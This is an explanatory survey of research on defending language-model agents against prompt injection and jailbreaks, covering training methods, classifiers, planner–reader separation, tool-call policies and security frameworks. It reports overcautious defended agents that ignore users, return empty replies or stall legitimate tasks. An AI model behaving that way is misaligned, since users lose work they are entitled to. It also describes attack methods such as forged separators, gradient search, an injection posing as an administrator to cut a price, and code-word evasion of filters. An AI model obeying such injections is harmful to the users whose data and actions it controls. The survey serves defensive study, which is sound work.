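In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, followed by the user, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. The model still had to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, such as a customer's request that a sales chatbot answer in Spanish. The training data therefore included both compatible and conflicting lower-ranked instructions.

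For compatible instructions, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into the poem, the length and the language. They placed these parts at different priority levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request together. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to answer.

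The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections for search results, rewarding it when an injection confused the target model. They then trained the target to answer as if the injection were absent. They assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result conflicts with what the user wants, so the target learned never to follow one. That rule would hinder an agent that has to install a program by following its README file.

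To test whether the training generalised, the researchers left some attacks out of it: injections through tools other than the browser, attempts to extract a password from the system prompt, and all jailbreaks. Resistance to these attacks still improved by up to 34%, compared with up to 63% on the main tests. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without any training, was much less effective.

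GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and even in 2024 the researchers expected powerful attacks to succeed. But researchers are still developing the idea of ranking instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top as more severe than those at the bottom.

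### A separate channel for data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reduced the ranking to two channels, one for the developer's instruction and one for data. Ordinary code puts reserved separator tokens between the two and deletes any copies of the separators from the data. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one copy can join the text on either side into another. An attacker can still write text that resembles a separator but can't produce the real one.

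The model learns what the separators mean only through training. Chen and colleagues left half of their training examples unchanged. In most of the others, they added an instruction from an unrelated example to the data section of the prompt and kept the original answer as the target. They sometimes put a forged reply before the added instruction to make the first task look finished.

One study tested two models of about 7 billion parameters by planting a command to print a particular word. Some handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models, but none succeeded more than 2% of the time after training. Attacks that searched for an effective wording succeeded more often. A language model that revised its attempts succeeded 9% of the time against one defended model and 36% against the other, while 500 steps of gradient search succeeded 58% and 56% of the time, respectively.

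### Preferred and hijacked answers

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri et al., 2024) traces StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which makes the right answer more likely but does not directly make the hijacked one less likely. A language model can produce so many different texts that both answers can become more likely, whereas in a classifier with a few labels, raising the probability of one lowers the others.

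SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describe the function but end with a stray question about dinosaurs. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the function, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is a reply about dinosaurs. For the injected input $x$, training minimises

$$L = \ln\!\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]}\Big), \qquad g(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

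Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The score $g(y)$ is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training leaves the preferred answer's probability unchanged and makes the hijacked answer $e^{50}$ times less likely, the difference between the scores is 50 and the loss falls to $\ln(1 + e^{-5})$, or about 0.007.

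SecAlign trains on simple injections prepared in advance. The min-max objective for images searches for the worst attack during training, but gradient search on a language model would take too long. Even so, the strongest search-based attack succeeded only 1% of the time against Mistral 7B trained with SecAlign and 8% against Llama 3 8B, compared with 27% and 45% when the same models were trained with StruQ. Chen and colleagues were surprised, and took the result as a hint that secure language models may be possible.

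### Marks on every token

A separator marks only the boundary between instruction and data. Some researchers have tried to mark the text itself inside the model. *ASIDE* rotates the vectors that represent data tokens, and Instructional Segment Embedding encodes the priority of each piece of text in its vectors. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers listed special vectors for each level of the instruction hierarchy as future work.

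Such a mark is useful because it stays with a token whatever its style, whereas Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by style. But the marked tokens still feed into the same calculation as the rest, and training still has to teach the model what the mark means. Even for a handful of separators, StruQ had to start each one from the embedding of an ordinary word such as "instruction", because fine-tuning alone could not teach the model a new token from scratch.

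### A stronger search

SecAlign's low attack success rates lasted about nine months. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked both StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' parameters. They first looked for text that drew the model's attention weights towards the injected instruction, then started an ordinary gradient search from that text.

The new attack succeeded against SecAlign more than half the time on both models when the attacker could add 25 tokens, and more often with longer additions. On Llama 3 8B, raising SecAlign's original limit of 20 tokens to 25 increased the success rate from 20% to 57.5%. The 20-token limit has no basis in practice, because an attacker's email can be much longer. Pandya and colleagues recommend testing a defence at several lengths and calling it strong only if the attack's success rate rises slowly as the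 length increases.

The test was small, with 40 cases and a single word as the attacker's goal, and the researchers concede that an attacker rarely knows the whole context window. An attacker is more likely to know the parameters, because developers publish them for many defended models. Nasr and colleagues later also defeated StruQ and an improved version of SecAlign.

### Google's experience with Gemini

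Google DeepMind trained Gemini against stronger attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how the company continuously ran a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model, and used what it learned to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant. The attacker did not know the user's private data or earlier conversation, so it developed its injections using invented data and conversations.

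The team writes that, with enough effort, a developer can use adversarial training to make a model harder to attack without a noticeable loss elsewhere, contrary to the common belief that such training always makes a model worse at other work. But they also call it "clearly not sufficient" alone, because it improves resistance to known attacks and nobody can list all the possible ones. Proofs of worst-case behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings. They think a defence can usually make an attack much harder and more expensive.

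### An attacker that trains alongside its targets

Another drawback of a fixed collection of attacks is that the model may learn to resist only those attacks, as Ye and colleagues' tests with forged reasoning suggested. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to keep finding new attacks while the target models trained to resist them.

Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as a web search or a coding job. The software chooses a defending model, a place where outside text enters the task, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to delete a directory. The attacker may edit one tool result or a few files that carry no special authority. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on what the defender did. It then submits a final version, which receives no reward if it breaks the rules.

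The software inserts the final version and lets the defender continue from that point. The attacker is rewarded if it reaches its goal. The defender is rewarded for resisting and for finishing the user's task, which discourages it from stopping work. Reinforcement learning then updates both. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that never changed.

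An attacker trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow type of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. In a separate test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. The researchers say this makes it the largest documented safety training run. In scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 more often than the human participants had. It also posed as a trusted administrator to an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and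 got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which newer models have since replaced.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole type of work (agentic coding) held out of training | Resisted more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89% in the best set |
| Competition scenarios with new attacks by GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded, averaged over attempts |
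| Attacks that people had written for the competition | None succeeded |
| Forged reasoning in a chat message | Resisted 95.9% of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the new training improved resistance, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy and it still failed nearly every time. The third row is weaker evidence because its attacks are static.

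The first row looks worse than the second partly because OpenAI made that test harder. For one of the held-out sets, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. The figures therefore don't estimate how often GPT-5.6 fails in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can learn a good deal from weaker attacks and still fail against many of the stronger ones.

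Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red was trained less on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. Some test cases were ambiguous or wrongly graded, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. The competition test also left out the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its models, which would have stopped some attacks. The researchers note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not find.

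GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns that GPT-Red's attacks share. A different attacker might do better, as the strongest one did against Gemini 4 Argon in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

### Too cautious to be useful

Training a model to ignore some instructions can also make it ignore ones it should follow. The model that OpenAI trained on the instruction hierarchy in 2024 followed most harmless requests about as well as before, but it got worse at answering innocent questions about its system prompt and more often refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers had designed the tests for these two problems to provoke such mistakes, and they expected few problems in normal use. The *GPT-Red* paper says OpenAI also measured this tendency in GPT-5.6 but gives no figure.

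SecAlign did more serious damage, which its original tests missed because they involved no agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign's training to Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model often ignored the user and returned an empty reply. The planted instruction had nearly always come last in training, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's context window, the last instruction is often the user's request.

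Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data largely solved this. The model then completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, up from 15.5% and above the undefended model's 59.8%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% without the defence. These results also depended on having the model being trained write the example answers itself. With answers from GPT-5 it completed 57.7% of tasks, and with answers from a much older OpenAI model only 15.5%.

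*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) reports a subtler problem with a defended agent that was told to change a password without further help. The agent needed a verification code, which it could have looked up with its tools, but it stopped and asked the user for the code. Training had repeatedly punished the model for acting on directions in tool results and had seldom rewarded it for acting on legitimate ones.

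Their remedy is to make the model behave as if the injection were not there. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks, many of which require following helpful directions in a tool result, and solves them. It then writes injections for the same tool results. The model in training sees the text with or without the injection and learns to reproduce the frozen copy's predictions on the clean text:

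$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

For each token $i$ of the solution, $q_i$ is the frozen copy's probability distribution, and $p_\theta$ is the trained model's distribution given the possibly injected text $h'_i$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Dhouib and colleagues compared this method with the improved recipe from *Meta-SecAlign*, which they call SecAlign++, on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google.

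| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | *AgentDyn* tasks completed | *AgentDyn* attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

*Fixed attacks. Tasks completed are those without an attack.*

The two defences are about equally secure here, but SecAlign++ lowers the task completion rate on *AgentDyn* by 16 percentage points, while RAISED lowers it by less than two. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow some outside instruction. A developer who looks only at attack success rate can choose a worse model. Doubling the length of SecAlign++ training on another model, Nvidia's Nemotron, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's score on a programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

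RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes, because it copies that model's behaviour on clean text.

### What a lower failure rate leaves open

All the attacks in the RAISED table are static. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, which learns from rewards for successful injections. Against most combinations of model and defence, it never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They leave open whether these combinations can resist adaptive attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". SecAlign had also looked secure until someone found a better way to search for attacks, which supports their caution.

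Training also depends on the surrounding software to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect privileged labels gives more influence to any text that carries one. If a bug or a careless developer puts a stranger's email under the user's label, a well-trained model becomes more likely to obey it. Even a correct label isn't always enough, as when an agent has no way to check whether a travel refund was approved.

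Training can lower the rate at which attacks succeed, sometimes greatly. How much this protects people depends partly on how many of them the attacker can reach. Google's researchers worry most about injections that work on many users at once, because these take few resources to build. If an attacker sends the same email to 100,000 assistants and it works 40% of the time, 40,000 attacks succeed. Training that cuts the rate to 1% reduces that number to 1,000.

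## What can be done outside the model?

Training has made some models much harder to hijack, but none resists every attack, so deployers also put protections around the model. Some are filters meant to recognise and block attacks. Others limit what the model can do when an attack does fool it.

### Training a filter from written rules

An input classifier scores the text going into a model, and an output classifier scores the text coming out. Ordinary software blocks the exchange if a score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built both kinds to stop jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main target was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that works on nearly every question in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions,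 so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

The training data start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these texts and combines them with known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks. Anthropic adds harmless conversations and fine-tunes two language models on the whole collection. Its staff can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new data.

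Chat products show an answer while the model is still generating it, so the output classifier has to check the answer before it is complete. After every token, it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off once that likelihood is too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be useful as a product.

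A revised version of the classifiers was practical. In an automated test on chemical weapons questions, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38 percentage points), and running the model cost 23.7% more. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so their results are little evidence of how well the revised version would have resisted them. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

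### Reading the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past these filters. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in code words, which seemed harmless when the output classifier checked the answer without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop a method that reduces capability even less.

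Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system cost 50% more to run.

To cut the cost, Anthropic put a linear probe in front of the classifier. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model computes anyway while writing, so it adds almost no work. It screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. The final score for those is

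$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% more computation. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, the testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

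### Why injections are harder to filter

A classifier is also a model trained on examples, and an attacker can search for text it misclassifies, as Ma and colleagues did with the injection filter PIGuard. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors of such filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Prompt injections are also harder to filter than weapons content. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a request to send a salary file is dangerous only if it comes from the wrong person. Constitutional classifiers would not protect the office worker, since her salary file has nothing to do with weapons.

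### A plan the stranger cannot change

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) reminds companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take. A worker's assistant still has a valid credential when a stranger tricks it into misusing its access, a problem known as the confused deputy.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by dividing the work between two language models, an idea that Willison had proposed earlier. The planning model decides which tools to use but sees only the user's request. The reading model sees the untrusted text but has no tools. When the worker asks for a summary of her inbox, the planning model writes a short program before either model has seen a message:

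1. Fetch this morning's messages.
2. Have the reading model summarise them.
3. Show the summary to the worker.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The stranger's sentences reach the reading model in line 2 and may well fool it. But the reading model can only return text, and no line of the program opens a salary file or sends anything.

Some requests do involve sending a file. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send the salary file to the company's accountant, whose address should be in this morning's mail. The stranger has sent a message pretending to be the accountant. The program has to open the file, get the address from the reading model and send the file there, but the reading model returns the stranger's address.

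The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. The address is labeled as coming from an outside email, and the file's label lists its permitted readers. Before the sending tool runs, the interpreter checks these labels against the employer's policy. The stranger is not a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the transfer or asks the worker to decide.

CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads cannot add a tool call to the program, and that a value can enter a tool call only if the policy allows it, given the value's source and permitted readers. Both guarantees hold even if an attack completely fools the model that reads the text. They depend on the worker's request being her own and on correct labels and policies. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only to urgent messages, a stranger's text can still influence that choice.

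The guarantee also does not cover some indirect leaks. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two against their own system, including one in which the attacker triggered errors. An outsider who can tell whether a program stopped with an error may learn something about the secret that caused it.

### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

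An independent test in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It also measured an attack success rate of 0%, but CaMeL completed about 20% fewer tasks than an undefended agent and used about five times as many tokens. The two tests used different models, which may explain part of the difference in results. *AttriGuard* attributes the lost usefulness to the planning model having to choose every step before the agent reads the messages.

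Their own defence, AttriGuard, avoids this by giving up the guarantee. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent with the commands in the outside text weakened, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. This lowered usefulness by about 3% and doubled the number of tokens. Fixed attacks never succeeded, while adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time.

### Labels that follow the data

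Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, also labels data but lets the model choose each step as it goes. Let $W(x)$ be the set of people who could have written a piece of text $x$, and $R(x)$ the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines $x$ with another text $y$, the labels become

$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

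A summary of the worker's inbox therefore has all twelve senders, including the stranger, as possible writers. Only people who may read all twelve messages may read the summary.

Ordinary code checks two rules before a tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted, and information may go only to its permitted readers. A deployer can relax the first rule for particular inputs, for instance by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but not its text.

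The first rule would stop nearly all useful work by an ordinary agent, because everything the agent does after opening an email depends on untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by hiding such text from the planning model. Suppose the worker asks the agent to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and software stores their text under a variable name. The planning model sees only the name.
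2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. Software stores the summary as another variable.
3. The planning model sends that variable to the colleague without having read it.

A planted instruction could leave the summary empty, but it couldn't change the recipient or add another call.

Costa and colleagues also consider the task of adding a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one by email. The planning model's next step depends on whether there is a request, so the second model is allowed to answer only yes or no. A policy can accept this answer because a single yes or no leaves little room for an injection. The second model then extracts the meeting details into another hidden variable. The stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but couldn't turn the task into a payment.

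FIDES's secrecy guarantee covers only where data go directly, not what an attacker could infer from which tools the agent calls. Noninterference, a stricter standard, would cover such inferences, but Costa and colleagues say it would essentially ban any tool call with visible effects after the agent had read private data.

In their AgentDojo tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. They did not use the yes-or-no restriction in these tests. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed with no attack, using GPT-4o, now an outdated model.

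| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Share of tasks with steps that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Some of the lost usefulness came from the model's errors. GPT-4o often confused the variable names, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. But many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

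### Rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the part of the agent that plans. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is software that sits between an existing agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may take, and Progent blocks any call that no rule permits.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The rules for the worker's summary might allow the agent only to read this morning's mail. If the stranger's message then causes the agent to try to send a file, the call fails because no rule permits it.

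Some tasks need more permissions along the way, so the language model may propose new rules after reading a tool's result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a planted instruction could use such updates to loosen the policy. Shi and colleagues' answer is a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ permits. If the solver finds that

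$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

the new policy $P'$ permits nothing new and takes effect at once. Otherwise someone has to approve it. This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first set of rules was right.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, the software approved every new permission to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two tools apart without knowing which to trust.

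### A small adaptive test of Progent

All three systems got their best-known results against fixed attacks, as did many earlier defences that were later broken. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent with injections written specifically for it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the rules. The injections described the harmful action as a routine step that had already been approved, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

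| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

*Averages over three runs, with eight user tasks in each environment.*

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test wasn't hard. The attack was a single handwritten template, with no automated search for a better one. On average it did worse than the fixed attack, probably because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. The office results don't test Progent, since the agent ignored every injection there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with defences like Progent being harder to beat than filters, but doesn't prove it.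 They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

Ma and colleagues' automated search did not raise the attack success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini either, which makes the case somewhat stronger. On this small model, however, the agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent than without it and needed about 15 times as many language model calls.

### Two capabilities out of three

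People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant usually can't rebuild its planner. Willison advises them not to build an agent that can see private data, reads text written by strangers and is also able to pass information to outsiders. This combination, which he calls the lethal trifecta, lets an attacker who writes some of that text make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

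The combination is easy to create by accident. A single GitHub connector could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could publish changes where the attacker would see them. Routes for sending data out, such as the image in EchoLeak, are especially easy to miss. Willison adds that even a link for the user to click can carry stolen data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an assistant much like the office worker's, which reads new mail from anyone, looks through the old mail and sends replies. As Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports, Meta says that an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session:

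- process untrustworthy input
- use sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The last item is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting files and making payments, which can do harm even if no data leaves the system.

The worker's employer could apply the rule in several ways. For the morning summary, it could stop the assistant from sending or deleting mail and from loading outside images. An assistant that answers customers could keep its sending tool but have no access to payroll files or old mail. One that works with salary data and sends messages could be limited to reading mail from colleagues, although an attacker who took over a colleague's account would still be able to reach it.

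Two capabilities can still be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and posts on a public site can spread an attacker's message without touching private data. Meta's diagram, as shown in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair "safe", which is too generous. Because the rule applies only within a session, it can also fail if the agent has a memory. The agent might save a false note while reading a stranger's email in one session, then act on it in a later session while working with private files, without breaking the rule in either.

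### Harm that breaks no rule

He and colleagues separate attacks that need an extra tool from those that only change the inputs to a tool the task already requires. Limiting the agent's tools stops the first group but does little against the second. If the worker asks the assistant to summarise customer feedback and post the summary on the company's website, one customer can try to get an advertisement into the post. The agent would still call the right tools in the right order. Progent likewise excludes from its scope attacks that trick an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options.

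False summaries are a similar problem. The CaMeL paper states that preventing them is not a goal, and neither Progent nor AttriGuard tries to. The stranger could get the assistant to leave out a colleague's warning about a fraudulent invoice, and the worker might then pay the invoice herself. FIDES could require trusted text for every input, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail.

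If the labels or policies are wrong, even a simple attack can defeat these systems. All three treat the user's request as trusted, which is a mistake if the user pastes in text that a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed form of FIDES, any label left unset defaults to trusted. Policies can fail too. If the assistant adds every correspondent to the address book, a rule that lets it email "anyone in the address book" lets it email a stranger who has written to the user.

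The hardest cases are requests that let outside text determine what the agent does, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit. He et al. exclude such requests from AttriGuard's scope, and Narisetty et al. call tasks that must act on untrusted text the deepest open problem in this area. A yes-or-no answer or a short menu of permitted actions helps when the deployer can list the possibilities in advance. A to-do list that may contain anything needs either a broad policy, which an attacker can exploit, or a person who checks each item.

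### Users who approve everything

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the usual fallback is to ask the user. This works only if the user reads the question and has the information to answer it. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to approve them automatically, and of attackers who learn to make the request sound reasonable. A worker who expects to send a file to her accountant may well approve an address that looks like the accountant's.

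Asking users for approval less often should help. In Progent's tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so an agent that proposed 50 changes in a day would interrupt its user three times. The solver's guarantee offers no protection if someone approves every expansion, so the 1.0% attack success rate with automatic approval reflects how seldom the language model proposed a harmful rule.

Products are moving towards asking users for permission less often. Willison reported in 2026 that auto mode, which removes most permission requests, had become the default in Claude Code for several kinds of subscription. Users may notice each request more when there are fewer of them, but protection then depends more on automatic checks.

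Some limits shouldn't depend on the user. Progent lets an employer set fixed rules that neither the language model nor an approved update can override. If a rule forbids sending payroll files outside the company, the agent can't send them even if the worker approves. The rule would also block sending them to an outside accountant, unless the employer lists the accountant's address in advance.

### Which layer stops which failure

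| Failure | Most useful layer | How it can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets weapons instructions from the model | Input and output classifiers | The exchange is in a code the classifiers miss |
| An email makes the agent take an extra action | CaMeL's fixed program, FIDES's checks or Progent's rules | The policy is too broad |
| A permitted tool sends private data to an outsider | CaMeL's or FIDES's labels, or no outward route | A label is wrong, or the data leak indirectly |
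| An email changes the details of a permitted action | Rules on the tool's inputs, then user approval | The false details look plausible |
| An email distorts a summary | Model training and filters, with no guarantee | The user doesn't check the original messages |
| A user approves a harmful action | A fixed rule, or no access to the tool | The job requires that action |

Several layers protect better than one only if they fail on different inputs. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier caught more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

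A trained model and a rule checker differ even more, since one judges text and the other compares tool calls with a list. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model, and 0.3% of the time when the rule checker Progent also checked its calls. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. These were fixed attacks, but an attacker who knew about both layers would look for a harmful action that the rules already permit.

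## What do security frameworks tell deployers to do?

When an employer buys an office assistant, its security team usually bases its defences on published frameworks, which auditors and customers also recognise, rather than on research papers. Several organisations have extended their frameworks to language models and agents. These documents are easy to confuse because they all cover prompt injection, but they serve different purposes.

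NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy that names and sorts attacks but doesn't set priorities for fixing them. OWASP, the software security foundation, ranks risks so that a team knows where to start, but an auditor can't use the ranking to check whether the team has fixed them. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. NIST also publishes controls, which are specific safeguards that an organisation puts in place and an auditor can check.

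### Two editions of NIST's taxonomy

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as chat assistants. It then sorts attacks by when they happen (during training or during use) and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier, so teams can check that they mean the same one. Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears under three goals because a planted instruction can stop a system from working, misdirect it or make it leak private information.

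The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly. The section on agent security fills less than one page of a report of about sixty.

The taxonomy pairs each category of attack with mitigations and assesses where they fall short, according to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation. In model extraction, for example, an attacker reconstructs a commercial model by sending it many queries. The provider can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker with enough resources can get around such measures. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model's output can reveal about any one training record, but it does not protect against someone copying the model.

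According to SecurityWeek, NIST also warned when it published the first edition in January 2024 that no foolproof method of protection existed. NIST doesn't recommend how much risk to accept in the 2025 edition either, because that depends on what the system is for. Deployers get a well-organised list of partial remedies and have to decide for themselves how much protection is enough.

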